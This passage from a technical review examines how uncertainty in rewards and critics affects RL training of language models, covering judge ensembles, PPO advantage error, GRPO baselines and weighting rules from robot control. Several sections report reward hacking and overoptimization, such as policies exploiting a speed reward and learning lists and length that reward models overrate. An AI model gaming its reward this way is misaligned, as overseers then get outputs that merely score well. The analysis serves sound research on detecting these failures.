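| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.5 | 32.12 | 32.13 | 39 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, DeepSeek-V3 | 2.5 | 46.01 | 46.00 | 29 | 24 |

The second column is the ratio of the variances of the 80 final gold rewards. Weighting made the outcomes more consistent in every case but never raised the average by more than chance would explain, so the lower risk comes from the smaller spread. The paper reports all seven reductions in risk as statistically significant, but with 80 policies per method, a standard test gives one-sided p-values of about 0.19 to 0.24 for the three smallest reductions (5 to 7 points).

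The GPT-2 comparison at least partly controls for smaller steps, because the researchers set the KL coefficients of the two versions, 0.2 and 0.05, so that the policies ended at similar distances from the starting policy. But all 80 runs used the same average of the ten heads as their reward, so the differences between runs reflect the randomness of training rather than the differences between reward models that the theory concerns.

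In the other six cases, a language model gave an interval for how pleasing readers would find a text. Each training reward was a fresh random number from that interval, and the interval's midpoint counted as the true reward. By design, the errors averaged zero and had known variances. The responses were at most 32 tokens long. The Qwen runs used a learning rate about 4,500 times lower than the GPT-2 runs, so their policies probably barely changed.

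Weighting helped more when the variances differed more, as in the simulations. Shortening the rating scale from 1–100 to 1–10 made the variances more alike, and the ratio of spreads fell from 4.5 to 1.8.

### Dropping responses that judges dispute

Liu and colleagues tested their rule by training a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with GRPO for 100 steps. Besides dropping disputed responses, they computed an average rating and a variance $v$ from each judge's output probabilities and weighted the judge by $1/(1+v)$. If one judge's average is 4 with a variance of 0.25 and the other's is 2 with a variance of 1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.5, and the combined rating is 3.2 instead of the unweighted 3. The weights determine how much each judge counts toward a response's rating, but they don't reduce the influence of a response that both judges are unsure about.

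The table shows scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, where the untrained model scored 0.257.

| Training reward | Without dropping | With dropping |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 | 0.342 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 0.296 | – |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 | 0.347 |
| GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, weighted average | 0.330 | 0.364 |
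| GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, whole-number ratings | – | 0.295 |

The best combination beat the best single judge by 0.025. The average score rose, which the experiments with inverse-variance weights have not shown. GPT-4o-mini both supplied some of the rewards and graded the benchmark, but the combination still ranked first when GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, regraded the responses. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the combination scored 0.412 against 0.406 for the best single judge, a difference within the variation between five training runs.

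Dropping disputed responses doesn't explain the gain on its own. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward and the second judge only identified which responses were disputed, dropping them added just 0.003. When both judges gave whole-number ratings, training with dropping ended up worse than training with either judge alone. Weighting the judges without dropping any responses also did worse than using the better judge alone.

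The results are very sensitive to the threshold. For Gemini and DeepSeek, on a smaller set of 1,000 prompts, the score was 0.314 without dropping.

| Threshold | Responses dropped | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 2% | 0.273 |
| 0.30 | 5% | 0.330 |
| 0.25 | 9% | 0.301 |
| 0.15 | 14% | 0.251 |

Removing 2% of the responses lowered the score by 0.041, but removing 5% raised it by 0.016. Differences between training runs are a more likely explanation for this pattern than an effect of the filtering, and the published confidence intervals for HealthBench reflect only the choice of prompts. Repeating the best and worst settings with several random seeds would show how much of the gain is real.

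GPT-4o-mini was also consistently the more lenient judge. In four further runs that paired it with a newer DeepSeek model, the rule dropped about a quarter of all responses, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of them. One dropped response argued for overriding a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, although the criteria explicitly required the opposite. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 and DeepSeek 1.96. Dropping it kept the policy from learning from GPT-4o-mini's mistaken rating, but also discarded DeepSeek's correct one. Applying a penalty or using the lower of the two ratings would have discouraged the response.

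## Weighting updates when a critic is also learned

The weights in the previous section account for uncertainty in the rewards. PPO also uses a learned critic, whose errors affect the advantage estimates even when every reward is exact. In many algorithms the critic learns partly from its own predictions, so an error in one prediction can spread to others. Researchers training simulated robots encountered this problem well before developers of language models did, and most rules for weighting by critic uncertainty come from their work.

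### Overestimation and bootstrapping

In robot control the critic is usually a Q-function. $Q(s,a)$ predicts the total future reward after action $a$ in state $s$. A common training target is

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count slightly less. Using one prediction as part of the target for another is called bootstrapping. The gap between the target and the current prediction is the temporal-difference error, or TD error.

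The maximum in this formula biases the target upward. Suppose a state has three actions, each with a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. This is the same selection effect as in best-of-$K$ sampling.

Bootstrapping then carries the overestimate back to earlier decisions. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, all rewards are zero, and every action in a state leads to the same next state. If the highest estimate at the last decision is too high by 0.85, the targets one decision earlier are too high by 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.76. Taking the highest of three estimates with new errors adds another 0.85, for a total overestimate of 1.61.

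| Decisions left | Average overestimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 2.29 |
| 10 | 5.51 |
| No end | 8.46 |

The true value is zero in every row. Using one Q-function to select the action and an independent one to estimate its value would remove the bias in this example, because the second function's errors would be unrelated to the choice. Many control algorithms instead train two Q-functions and use the lower estimate, which can be too low.

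Robots choose from a continuous range of actions, so a policy network trained to find highly rated actions replaces the maximum over actions. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting loop, in which the policy moves towards overrated actions and their values then enter more of the critic's targets. An agent that keeps acting in its environment will eventually try an overrated action and see the poor result, which an agent trained offline on a fixed set of recordings cannot do.

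Wu, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, observed the loop in an offline method called BEAR. When they trained it on recordings of a simulated robot hand, performance often peaked early and then dropped, sometimes to where it had started. The drops began within five epochs of when the critic's targets greatly exceeded the agent's actual returns.

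PPO's critic predicts the average reward under the current policy. It doesn't take a maximum over actions, so it avoids the overestimation that a maximum can cause. Its errors affect the policy through the advantage.

### How critic error enters PPO's advantage

PPO usually computes advantages by generalised advantage estimation (GAE). Write $V(s_t)$ for the critic's prediction just before token $t$. GAE adds up the TD errors from that token onwards:

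$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the size of an uncertainty penalty. At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is a single TD error, so it depends heavily on the critic's next prediction. At $\lambda = 1$, with $\gamma = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is the total remaining reward minus $V(s_t)$.

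Now let $e_t$ be the critic's error at token $t$, its prediction minus the true expected reward. Each $\delta_t$ contains $\gamma e_{t+1} - e_t$. A later error $e_{t+l}$ therefore appears twice in the sum, once with the factor $-(\gamma\lambda)^l$ and once with $\gamma(\gamma\lambda)^{l-1}$, and the two add up to $\gamma(1-\lambda)(\gamma\lambda)^{l-1}$. The current error appears only once. The total error in the advantage is

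$$-e_t + \gamma(1-\lambda)\sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, e_{t+1+k}$$

with no error after the response has ended.

At $\lambda = 1$ only $-e_t$ remains. The critic makes this prediction before the policy chooses the token, so the error is part of the baseline and averages out of the gradient, but it still adds noise. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a partial solution has a 20% chance of ending in one, and the critic predicts 60%. A success then gets an advantage of +0.4 instead of +0.8, and a failure gets −0.6 instead of −0.2. The expected update is unchanged, but the average squared advantage doubles from 0.16 to 0.32.

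When $\lambda$ is lower, the critic's errors at later tokens also affect the advantage, and these depend on the tokens the policy chose. Suppose a critic is accurate except that it overrates confident-sounding text by 0.3. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 1$, a token that leads into 60 tokens of such text gains about 0.29 in advantage. This bonus recurs in every batch, so the policy learns to sound confident even though the reward is exact. The final reward has little direct effect on the advantages of early tokens, since its weight 200 tokens before the end is $0.95^{200}$, or about 0.00004.

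Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *LE CRITIQUE*, say that developers should generally avoid lower values of $\lambda$ with language models because of this bias, and they used $\lambda = 1$ in their main experiments. They varied $\lambda$ in only one test, where they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning puzzles and compared $\lambda = 1$ with $\lambda = 0.999888$. They chose the lower value so that a token 8,192 tokens before the end keeps 40% of the final reward signal. But this lower value clearly raised the reward, both with an ordinary critic and with one that could see the correct answer.

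That result comes from one task and two random seeds, but it fits the formula. At $\lambda = 0.95$, nearly all the weight on later errors falls on the next several dozen tokens, where one overrated phrase can dominate. At 0.999888, the weight is spread over thousands of tokens, and many errors may cancel. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons mostly did not test this range. DeepSeek-R1's developers, for example, report only 0.95 and 1. A value that suits a 200-token response can be far too low for one of 8,000 tokens, so setting $\lambda$ by response length makes more sense than copying it from another project.

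### The error of critics in language models

When the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, a critic should predict the probability that the policy will finish correctly. *Start Classifying* (2026) measures this probability for 7,680 partial solutions to problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition by letting the policy complete each one 256 times. The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with PPO at $\lambda = 1$.

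The standard critic, which learns by minimising squared error, was overconfident about solutions that were likely to fail. Where the true chance of success was below one half, its Brier score, a squared error for predicted probabilities, was 0.296, compared with 0.121 for a critic trained with HL-Gauss. The HL-Gauss critic divides the range of possible values into 101 bins and predicts a probability for each, learning from targets that spread some probability over neighbouring bins. It passes only the mean of its predictions to PPO.

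The advantages showed the same bias. With the standard critic, they averaged −0.597 for failed responses and +0.227 for successful ones. An unbiased critic's advantages average zero across all responses, but these would average zero only if 72% of the sampled positions came from successful responses. If half did, the critic overestimated the policy's chances by about 0.19 on average. With HL-Gauss, the averages were close to −0.46 and +0.46.

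*Start Classifying* gives a doubtful explanation for the improvement. It treats equal averages as the ideal and links the imbalance to weaker learning from rare successes, but equal averages indicate an unbiased critic only when successes and failures are equally common. PPO implementations also commonly subtract the batch mean from the advantages. The ratio of the two averages then depends only on the fraction of positions that come from successes, not on the critic's predictions. The paper says that normalising doesn't remove the imbalance, but subtracting the mean does remove the part due to a constant bias. The remaining errors vary from one partial solution to the next, and at $\lambda = 1$ they add noise, so less noise is a simpler explanation for the improvement.

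Accuracy improved consistently, with the average across five mathematics competitions rising from 15.9% to 18.7%. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 15.3% to 17.2%, and accuracy on question answering with a search tool rose from 44.9% to 47.1%. Even the better critic was poorly calibrated, with an average error of about 21 percentage points. All the models were Qwen models with 4 to 7 billion parameters.

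Developers can check for constant bias without any extra continuations. At $\lambda = 1$, the average advantage in a batch, before any normalisation, estimates the critic's average error with the sign reversed. If it stays at −0.2, the critic is overrating the policy by 0.2. A more common measure, explained variance, would miss this:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

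Here $R$ is the reward a response received. Adding 0.2 to every prediction leaves both variances unchanged, so the average advantage is also worth logging.

### What GRPO removes and what it leaves

GRPO has no critic, so it avoids critic error, bootstrapping and the choice of $\lambda$, but it does not correct errors in the reward. It replaces the critic's prediction with a group mean, which is noisy. For pass/fail rewards with a success rate of $p$, Venkatraman and colleagues give the variance of the mean reward of the other responses in the group as $p(1-p)/(K-1)$, where $K$ is the group size. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 0.19 for a group of 8 and 0.13 for a group of 16. A critic must be more accurate than that to provide a better baseline at the first token. Later in the response, the critic has an advantage because it can take the preceding text into account.

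GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so if a solution recovers from a wrong turn, the update reinforces the wrong turn along with the rest. Responses in which the same mistake leads to failure correct this on average, but this requires more samples.

Groups in which all responses have equal rewards provide no signal, and groups that differ only on a minor part of the reward can do harm. *LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained language models that write many tokens in parallel, and rewarded both correct answers and speed. When every answer in a group was wrong, only speed affected their relative rewards, which often led to reward hacking. *LightningRL* therefore discarded prompts unless at least one answer was correct and the speeds differed enough. Without this filter, training on grade-school mathematics eventually collapsed.

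The better baseline depends on the task. In experiments by Venkatraman and colleagues, an ordinary critic beat the group mean on reasoning puzzles, but did slightly worse on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs and clearly worse on Sudoku. Giving the critic information hidden from the policy, such as the solved grid, made it the best option on all three. The extra information doesn't bias the gradient at $\lambda = 1$, as long as it doesn't depend on the tokens the policy is about to write.

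The same paper introduces TETHER, which mixes the two baselines according to how well the critic has been predicting:

$$b_{i,t} = (1-\rho)\, \bar R_{-i} + \rho\, V(s_{i,t})$$

Here $\bar R_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other responses in the group. After each batch, TETHER finds the $\rho$ that would have predicted the rewards best:

$$\hat\rho = \frac{\sum (R_i - \bar R_{-i})(V - \bar R_{-i})}{\sum (V - \bar R_{-i})^2}$$

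It blends this into a running average and uses the result for the next batch, so no response affects its own baseline. Training starts at $\rho = 0$, with the group mean alone. TETHER did better than the ordinary critic on all four tasks. It beat the group mean on the puzzles and formal proofs, matched it on programs and did worse on Sudoku. Each comparison used two or three seeds. A single $\rho$ covers the whole batch, so TETHER adjusts for the critic's overall accuracy but can't adjust for its errors on particular tokens.

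### Weighting the value loss

Methods from robot control assign a separate weight to each training example. Lee, Laskin and colleagues (2021), in *SUNRISE*, train five agents, each with its own Q-function, and multiply the squared TD error by

$$w = \sigma\big(-T \cdot \mathrm{std}(s', a')\big) + 0.5$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $T$ is a constant, and std is the standard deviation of the five target Q-values at the next state and action. The weight is 1 when all five agree and approaches 0.5 as they diverge. Only the value loss is weighted. When choosing actions, SUNRISE favours uncertain ones by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the average Q-value. The agent therefore explores where its critics disagree, but learns less from each target there.

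SUNRISE improved on standard algorithms in nearly all of the tests with simulated robots and Atari games, but those gains reflect the combined effects of weighting, exploration and the ensemble. To isolate the weighting, Lee and colleagues trained the same ensemble with and without it on simulated robots, adding random noise to the rewards. The agents with weighting learned faster and reached higher scores. In a harder test on a humanoid robot, with ten runs per method, random weights between 0.5 and 1 did worse than the weights SUNRISE computed. The benefit therefore depended on which targets got less weight, and smaller steps can't explain it. But the added noise had the same variance everywhere, and the weight depends on the next state's value, not the current reward. The noise test therefore shows that weighting helps when rewards are noisy, but not that it can identify which rewards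 are wrong.

UWAC, the method of Wu and colleagues, weights both the value loss and the policy loss:

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\beta}{\mathrm{Var}[Q(s',a')]}\,(Q(s,a) - y)^2\right], \qquad L_\pi = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\beta}{\mathrm{Var}[Q(s,a)]}\; Q(s,a)\right]$$

The variance comes from 100 passes through the Q-function with different random dropout patterns, and $\beta$ sets the overall scale. The policy learns less from the critic's ratings of high-variance actions. Because no gradient flows through the variance, the update doesn't push the policy toward actions just because their variance is low.

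Wu and colleagues trained UWAC on fixed recordings of simulated walking robots and of the robot hand on which BEAR had failed. A score of 0 represents a random policy and 100 an expert. On human demonstrations of twirling a pen, UWAC scored 65.0 and BEAR −1.0. UWAC also beat BEAR on the other three human datasets, but scored only 10.7 on opening a door and 0.5 on moving a ball. On the walking robots, other offline methods beat UWAC on all six datasets from random policies or mixed training histories.

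The ablation removed both weights but kept dropout and the limit on how steeply the Q-function can change. This version did worse than the original BEAR, so the weights accounted for the improvement on the hand tasks. Removing both together doesn't show which one mattered. Dividing by the standard deviation instead of the variance made no noticeable difference.

*Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty Estimation* (Mai, Mani and Paull, 2022) applies inverse-variance weighting to the critic. Suppose a critic has two noisy targets for the same value, 1.0 with a variance of 0.25 and 4.0 with a variance of 4. Their plain average is 2.5, with a variance of 1.06. Weighting each by its inverse variance gives 1.18, with a variance of 0.24. Bootstrapped targets vary widely in noise, so weighting them equally wastes data.

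In inverse-variance RL, a method from Mai and colleagues, the variance covers both epistemic uncertainty about the Q-value and randomness in the environment. They argue that earlier methods based on sampled ensembles don't capture all of this uncertainty. They report that inverse-variance RL needs significantly less experience to learn discrete and continuous control tasks.

The method of Gao, Lai and colleagues, called CWAC, sets the weight relative to the average uncertainty:

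$$w = \left(\frac{\mathrm{mean}(\sigma)}{\sigma + c}\right)^{\beta_w}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the return that the critic predicts, $c$ is a small constant, and the exponent $\beta_w$ is normally 2. The table compares the four rules on a batch of four targets, with $T$ and UWAC's $\beta$ set to 1, Wu and colleagues' cap of 1.5 on the inverse variance included, and $c$ ignored. The third column shows the weights from the basic inverse-variance rule as shares of the batch total.

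| Standard deviation | SUNRISE | Inverse variance, share of total (%) | UWAC | CWAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 75 | 1.5 | 14.1 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 19 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

SUNRISE's weights can differ by a factor of at most two. Under the basic inverse-variance rule, one target gets three quarters of the total weight, and the batch of four is equivalent to only about 1.7 equally weighted examples. CWAC's weights have the same ratios but average 4.7 instead of 1, so they also make the step larger. As with RAPO, a few near-zero variance estimates can dominate the update, but a cap like UWAC's prevents this.

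CWAC, which builds on SAC, outperformed it on all 22 simulated control tasks tested. On six standard ones, its average return was 5,792, compared with 4,127 for SAC. But besides weighting updates, CWAC lowers its value estimates by a random multiple of $\sigma$ and changes how the critic learns $\sigma$. Gao, Lai and colleagues tested the effect of removing only the weighting on just one task, a two-legged walking robot. Performance dropped noticeably without it, and an exponent of 4 made training unstable. With ten runs per setting, this is good evidence for that task, but it doesn't show how much weighting contributed to the gains on the other 21.

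### Prioritising large errors

Prioritised experience replay methods do nearly the opposite. They store past transitions and train more often on those with large TD errors, on the theory that the critic has most to learn from them. But uncertain targets also tend to produce large TD errors, so these methods can end up emphasising noise.

Suppose the critic's prediction for transition A is wrong by 1 and its target is almost exact. Its prediction for transition B is correct, but the target has noise with a standard deviation of 3. The average size of B's TD error is about 2.4, so prioritised replay would train on B more than twice as often, although the critic has nothing to learn from it. Inverse-variance weighting would favour A. If the noise in B averages zero, the extra training on B mostly wastes computation. If bootstrapping has pushed the targets upward, as Gao, Lai and colleagues assume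 in their proof, prioritising reinforces the overestimation.

Prioritising did better in the paper's experiments than the proof suggests. LAP, a refined version of prioritised replay included as a comparison, scored higher than SAC on 18 of the 22 tasks. On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, however, it scored only 2,687, compared with 3,906 for SAC.

Prioritising makes sense when targets are nearly exact and informative transitions are rare, as when a single reward at the end of a long game has to spread back through the critic. Down-weighting makes sense when the noise varies a lot and can exceed the critic's real errors. A developer with an estimate of $\sigma$ could prioritise by the TD error divided by $\sigma$, which is large only when the error exceeds what noise would explain. In the example, this gives A a high priority and B an ordinary one.

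### CVPO and the spread of critic values

In *CVPO*, Jia, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) train a language model on mathematics and weight each advantage by an amount that depends on what they call value variance. They compute this as the standard deviation of the critic's predictions along one response, so it measures how much the predictions change, not how uncertain the critic is. The spread is large when a critic correctly predicts 0.2 at the start of a solution and 0.9 near the end, but zero when it wrongly predicts 0.9 throughout.

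Write $\sigma_i$ for the spread in response $i$ and $\mu$ for the average spread among responses to the same prompt. The published weights are

$$w_{\text{correct}} = 1 + \alpha\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(k(\sigma_i - \mu)\big), \qquad w_{\text{wrong}} = 1 - \alpha\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(k(\mu - \sigma_i)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ and $k$ are constants. According to the text, the method should restrain correct responses with a high spread and punish wrong responses more when their spread is low. Both formulas do the reverse. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the weight of a correct response rises from about 1.0 to 1.3 as its spread grows, and that of a wrong response rises from about 0.7 to 1.0. Anyone reimplementing CVPO should check which version the experiments used.

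CVPO also gives different weights to easy and hard problems, and the ablation tests the two parts separately. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. VAPO is the critic-based method that CVPO modifies.

| Method | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | AMC 2023 (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.6 | 1.1 | 19.8 | 25.1 |
| GRPO variant | 13.7 | 10.2 | 46.8 | 66.5 |
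| VAPO | 14.4 | 4.6 | 44.1 | 45.2 |
| VAPO with spread weights | 18.8 | 10.0 | 67.6 | 76.5 |
| CVPO, both parts | 23.7 | 13.3 | 72.0 | 80.2 |

The spread weights account for most of the gain over VAPO, but they also change the balance between successes and failures. At an average spread, a correct response gets a weight of 1.15 and a wrong one 0.85. The natural control would use those two constants for every response, but Jia and colleagues don't report one. The VAPO baseline was also weak, finishing 21 points behind the GRPO variant on MATH-500. One possible reason is the critic's training, which used a $\lambda$ of 0.1 according to the paper. At that value, the critic learns almost entirely from its prediction for the next token, and the final reward reaches early tokens only after many updates.

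### From simulated robots to language models

The control experiments show that weighting can stabilise a critic that learns from its own predictions. Much of that benefit may not carry over to PPO on language models. The targets for PPO's critic don't take a maximum over actions, and at $\lambda = 1$ developers can train the critic on the rewards that complete responses received, which leaves no bootstrapping error for the weights to reduce.

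Noise in those targets still varies. For a pass/fail reward with success probability $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is largest for evenly balanced cases. A standard loss for classification already corrects for this. Let $y$ be the outcome, 0 or 1. The derivative of half the squared error with respect to the prediction is $p - y$, and that of the cross-entropy is

$$\frac{p - y}{p(1-p)}$$

This is the squared-error gradient weighted by the inverse variance, which is estimated from the critic's own prediction. *Start Classifying* includes such a critic as a control. Compared with squared error, it raised the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts from 38.5% to 45.7% but lowered average accuracy from 15.9% to 15.5%. The two critics also differ in their output layer, so the comparison is only a rough test of inverse-variance weighting.

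The source of the error differs as well. A simulator usually computes rewards exactly, so the critic's uncertainty is about the future. In RLHF the reward model may be wrong, and several critics trained on its scores can learn to predict the same wrong score. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* tests Q-function disagreement against misleading rewards. It combines this disagreement with the variance among three simulated annotators and reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking in grid worlds. Its other tests use simulated robots, and none of its tests involve a reward model that reads text.

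An ensemble of critics would also take a lot of compute, because a language model's critic is often as large as the policy, whereas SUNRISE's five agents are small networks. Several value heads on one backbone would be practical, but they would share its errors, as reward heads do. None of the language-model experiments described here weights PPO's updates by disagreement between critics.

Even with a good uncertainty estimate, shrinking the advantage is an odd way to handle a bad critic when $\lambda$ is 1. For the partial solution with a 20% chance of success that the critic rates at 60%, a success should have an advantage of +0.8 but gets +0.4. Halving the advantage because the critic is unsure reduces it further, to +0.2. If the group's success rate is 25%, using that as the baseline gives +0.75. The reward is not in doubt here, so replacing the unreliable baseline keeps information that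 weighting would discard.

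## Errors that uncertainty weighting misses or makes worse

Penalties and weights help only if the estimated uncertainty is high where scores are wrong and low where they are right. If several reward models agree on a wrong score, the error affects the policy in full. If they disagree about a correct score, the policy learns less from it than it should. Training also tends to push the policy toward responses that are scored too high with low estimated uncertainty, because nothing offsets their excess reward.

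### Errors that every judge makes

Afrin and Shihab use the word "judge" for both reward models and language models that rate responses. They split the error of judge $j$ into two parts:

$$e_j = c + u_j$$

The common part $c$ is the same for all judges but varies from response to response, and $u_j$ is specific to one judge. If the parts are independent and there are $J$ judges, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

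where $\bar e$ is the error of the judges' mean score and $D$ is their disagreement. Averaging reduces only the judge-specific error, and disagreement measures only the judge-specific error. Disagreement therefore contains no information about the errors that survive averaging.

Take four judges whose common and judge-specific errors both have a variance of 0.5. The error variance of their mean is 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625, and their disagreement is 0.375. (The earlier formula for disagreement, which divides by $K-1$, gives 0.5.) One judge alone has an error variance of 1, so the panel is worth 1/0.625 = 1.6 independent judges. With an average correlation of $\rho$ between the judges' errors, the effective number of judges is

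$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is 0.5, so even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only two independent ones. The table compares this panel with two others whose judges are equally accurate.

| Variance of common error | Variance of judge-specific error | Error variance of the mean | Disagreement | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 4 |
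| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.925 | 0.075 | 1.1 |

From the first row to the last, disagreement falls to a tenth of its initial value while the error variance nearly quadruples. A developer who chose the panel with the least disagreement would therefore get the one with the highest error variance.

Selecting the highest-scoring response makes the common error matter more. If true quality has a variance of 1 and all the distributions are normal, the middle panel overstates the highest-scoring of 16 responses by 0.87 points on average, and 0.69 of those points are common error. On average, the judges disagree no more about that response than about any other, because the mean of independent normal errors is unrelated to their variance. A disagreement penalty can help only if some kinds of response have larger judge-specific errors than others.

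Real panels look more like the lower rows. Afrin and Shihab measured an effective size of about 1.5 for four reward models, two built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine large language models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Five of the nine were equivalent to 2.0 on average, and at the measured correlation of 0.39, adding more similar judges could not raise the figure above 2.6. Removing any one of six of the judges slightly raised accuracy.

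A developer can't identify an error shared by every judge from the scores alone. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding any function $h(x,y)$ that averages zero over the responses to a prompt to the true quality, and subtracting it from every judge's error. The scores don't change, so neither does any statistic computed from them. For example, four judges might each give a plain answer 5 points and the same answer in list form 7 points. The scores fit equally well whether the list is really 2 points better or every judge overrates it by 2.

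Deciding between them takes outside evidence or an assumption about how the errors arise. Outside evidence has errors too. If a developer measures the four judges against a reference whose own noise has a variance of 0.5, their mean will appear to have an error variance of 1.125 instead of 0.625, because noise in the reference is indistinguishable from an error that all the judges share. A second reference with independent noise solves this. The developer computes each judge's errors against both references and takes the covariance between the two sets of errors, which cancels the noise. But independent references are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families. The two judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

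In a training run, a common error looks like success. The proxy reward rises, disagreement stays flat, and only an independent held-out score falls.

### Reward models with different pretraining

Reward models might share fewer errors if they had less training in common. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* by pretraining five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of text they saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

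On held-out comparisons, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. For the largest size on summaries of Reddit posts, accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But the models often selected different responses. Given the same 16 summaries, two of these models chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 40% if they didn't.

Reward models with the same pretraining share some errors, which an ensemble of them does not detect. When one of the largest reward models chose the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining gave those summaries an average of 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning would therefore detect less than half of the overstatement that an ensemble with varied pretraining detects, and neither detects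 errors common to all 25 models.

The difference also appeared in policy training. The table shows the gold reward of dialogue assistants trained with PPO using the smallest reward models, at two values of the KL coefficient. Each ensemble had five members.

| Training reward | KL coefficient 0.05 | KL coefficient 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 1.50 | 0.04 |
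| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Every policy got worse under the weaker KL penalty, which is a sign of overoptimization. The pretraining ensemble declined the least. Subtracting the standard deviation helped the fine-tuning ensemble slightly but made the pretraining ensemble worse, so better members helped more than penalizing their disagreement. With larger reward models, most of the declines disappeared over this range.

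These gold rewards may be too favourable because they come from a larger T5 model trained on the same preference data as the reward models it evaluated. Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimization when they evaluated with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data.

They also identified five behaviors that policies acquired even with the pretraining ensemble. Dialogue assistants used lists in roughly half of their outputs, although lists appeared in only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left fewer details that could be wrong. The policies trained on individual reward models changed in the same directions, so the ensemble members all gave higher rewards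 to these behaviors.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate in the same way. The penalty for disagreement can then be too small to offset an error the members share. For example, if reward models add an average of 1 point for every extra 100 words, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between models, then $L$ hundred extra words earn a mean bonus of $L$ with a variance of $0.01L^2$. A variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ leaves a bonus of $L - 0.005L^2$, which keeps rising until the response is 10,000 words longer. Subtracting the standard deviation instead leaves $0.9L$, which rises without limit.

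Comparing the policy's outputs with the preference data reveals such habits without another judge. If lists make up 8% of both preferred and rejected responses but half of the policy's responses, the reward models are extrapolating. The same comparison works for length, copying, numbers, apologies or any other feature that a program can count. It shows that the policy's outputs now differ from the preference data, but a person still has to decide whether the change is an improvement.

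### Weighting rules on 31 panels

If judges share errors to different degrees, a weighting rule might still do better than the panel's plain mean. Afrin and Shihab tested this with five judges and all 31 panels they can form. They had a language model with 360 million parameters write up to 32 answers to each of 320 GSM8K problems. They set aside 120 problems for testing and used the other 200 to fit the rules and estimate the error variance.

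The table shows how six rules for selecting an answer performed when all five judges chose among 32 answers. Covariance weighting gives less weight to judges whose errors are large or overlap with other judges' errors. CARE estimates a hidden factor that influences several judges.

| Rule | Correct answers selected (%) | As a count out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 7.5 | 9 |
| CARE | 9.2 | 11 |
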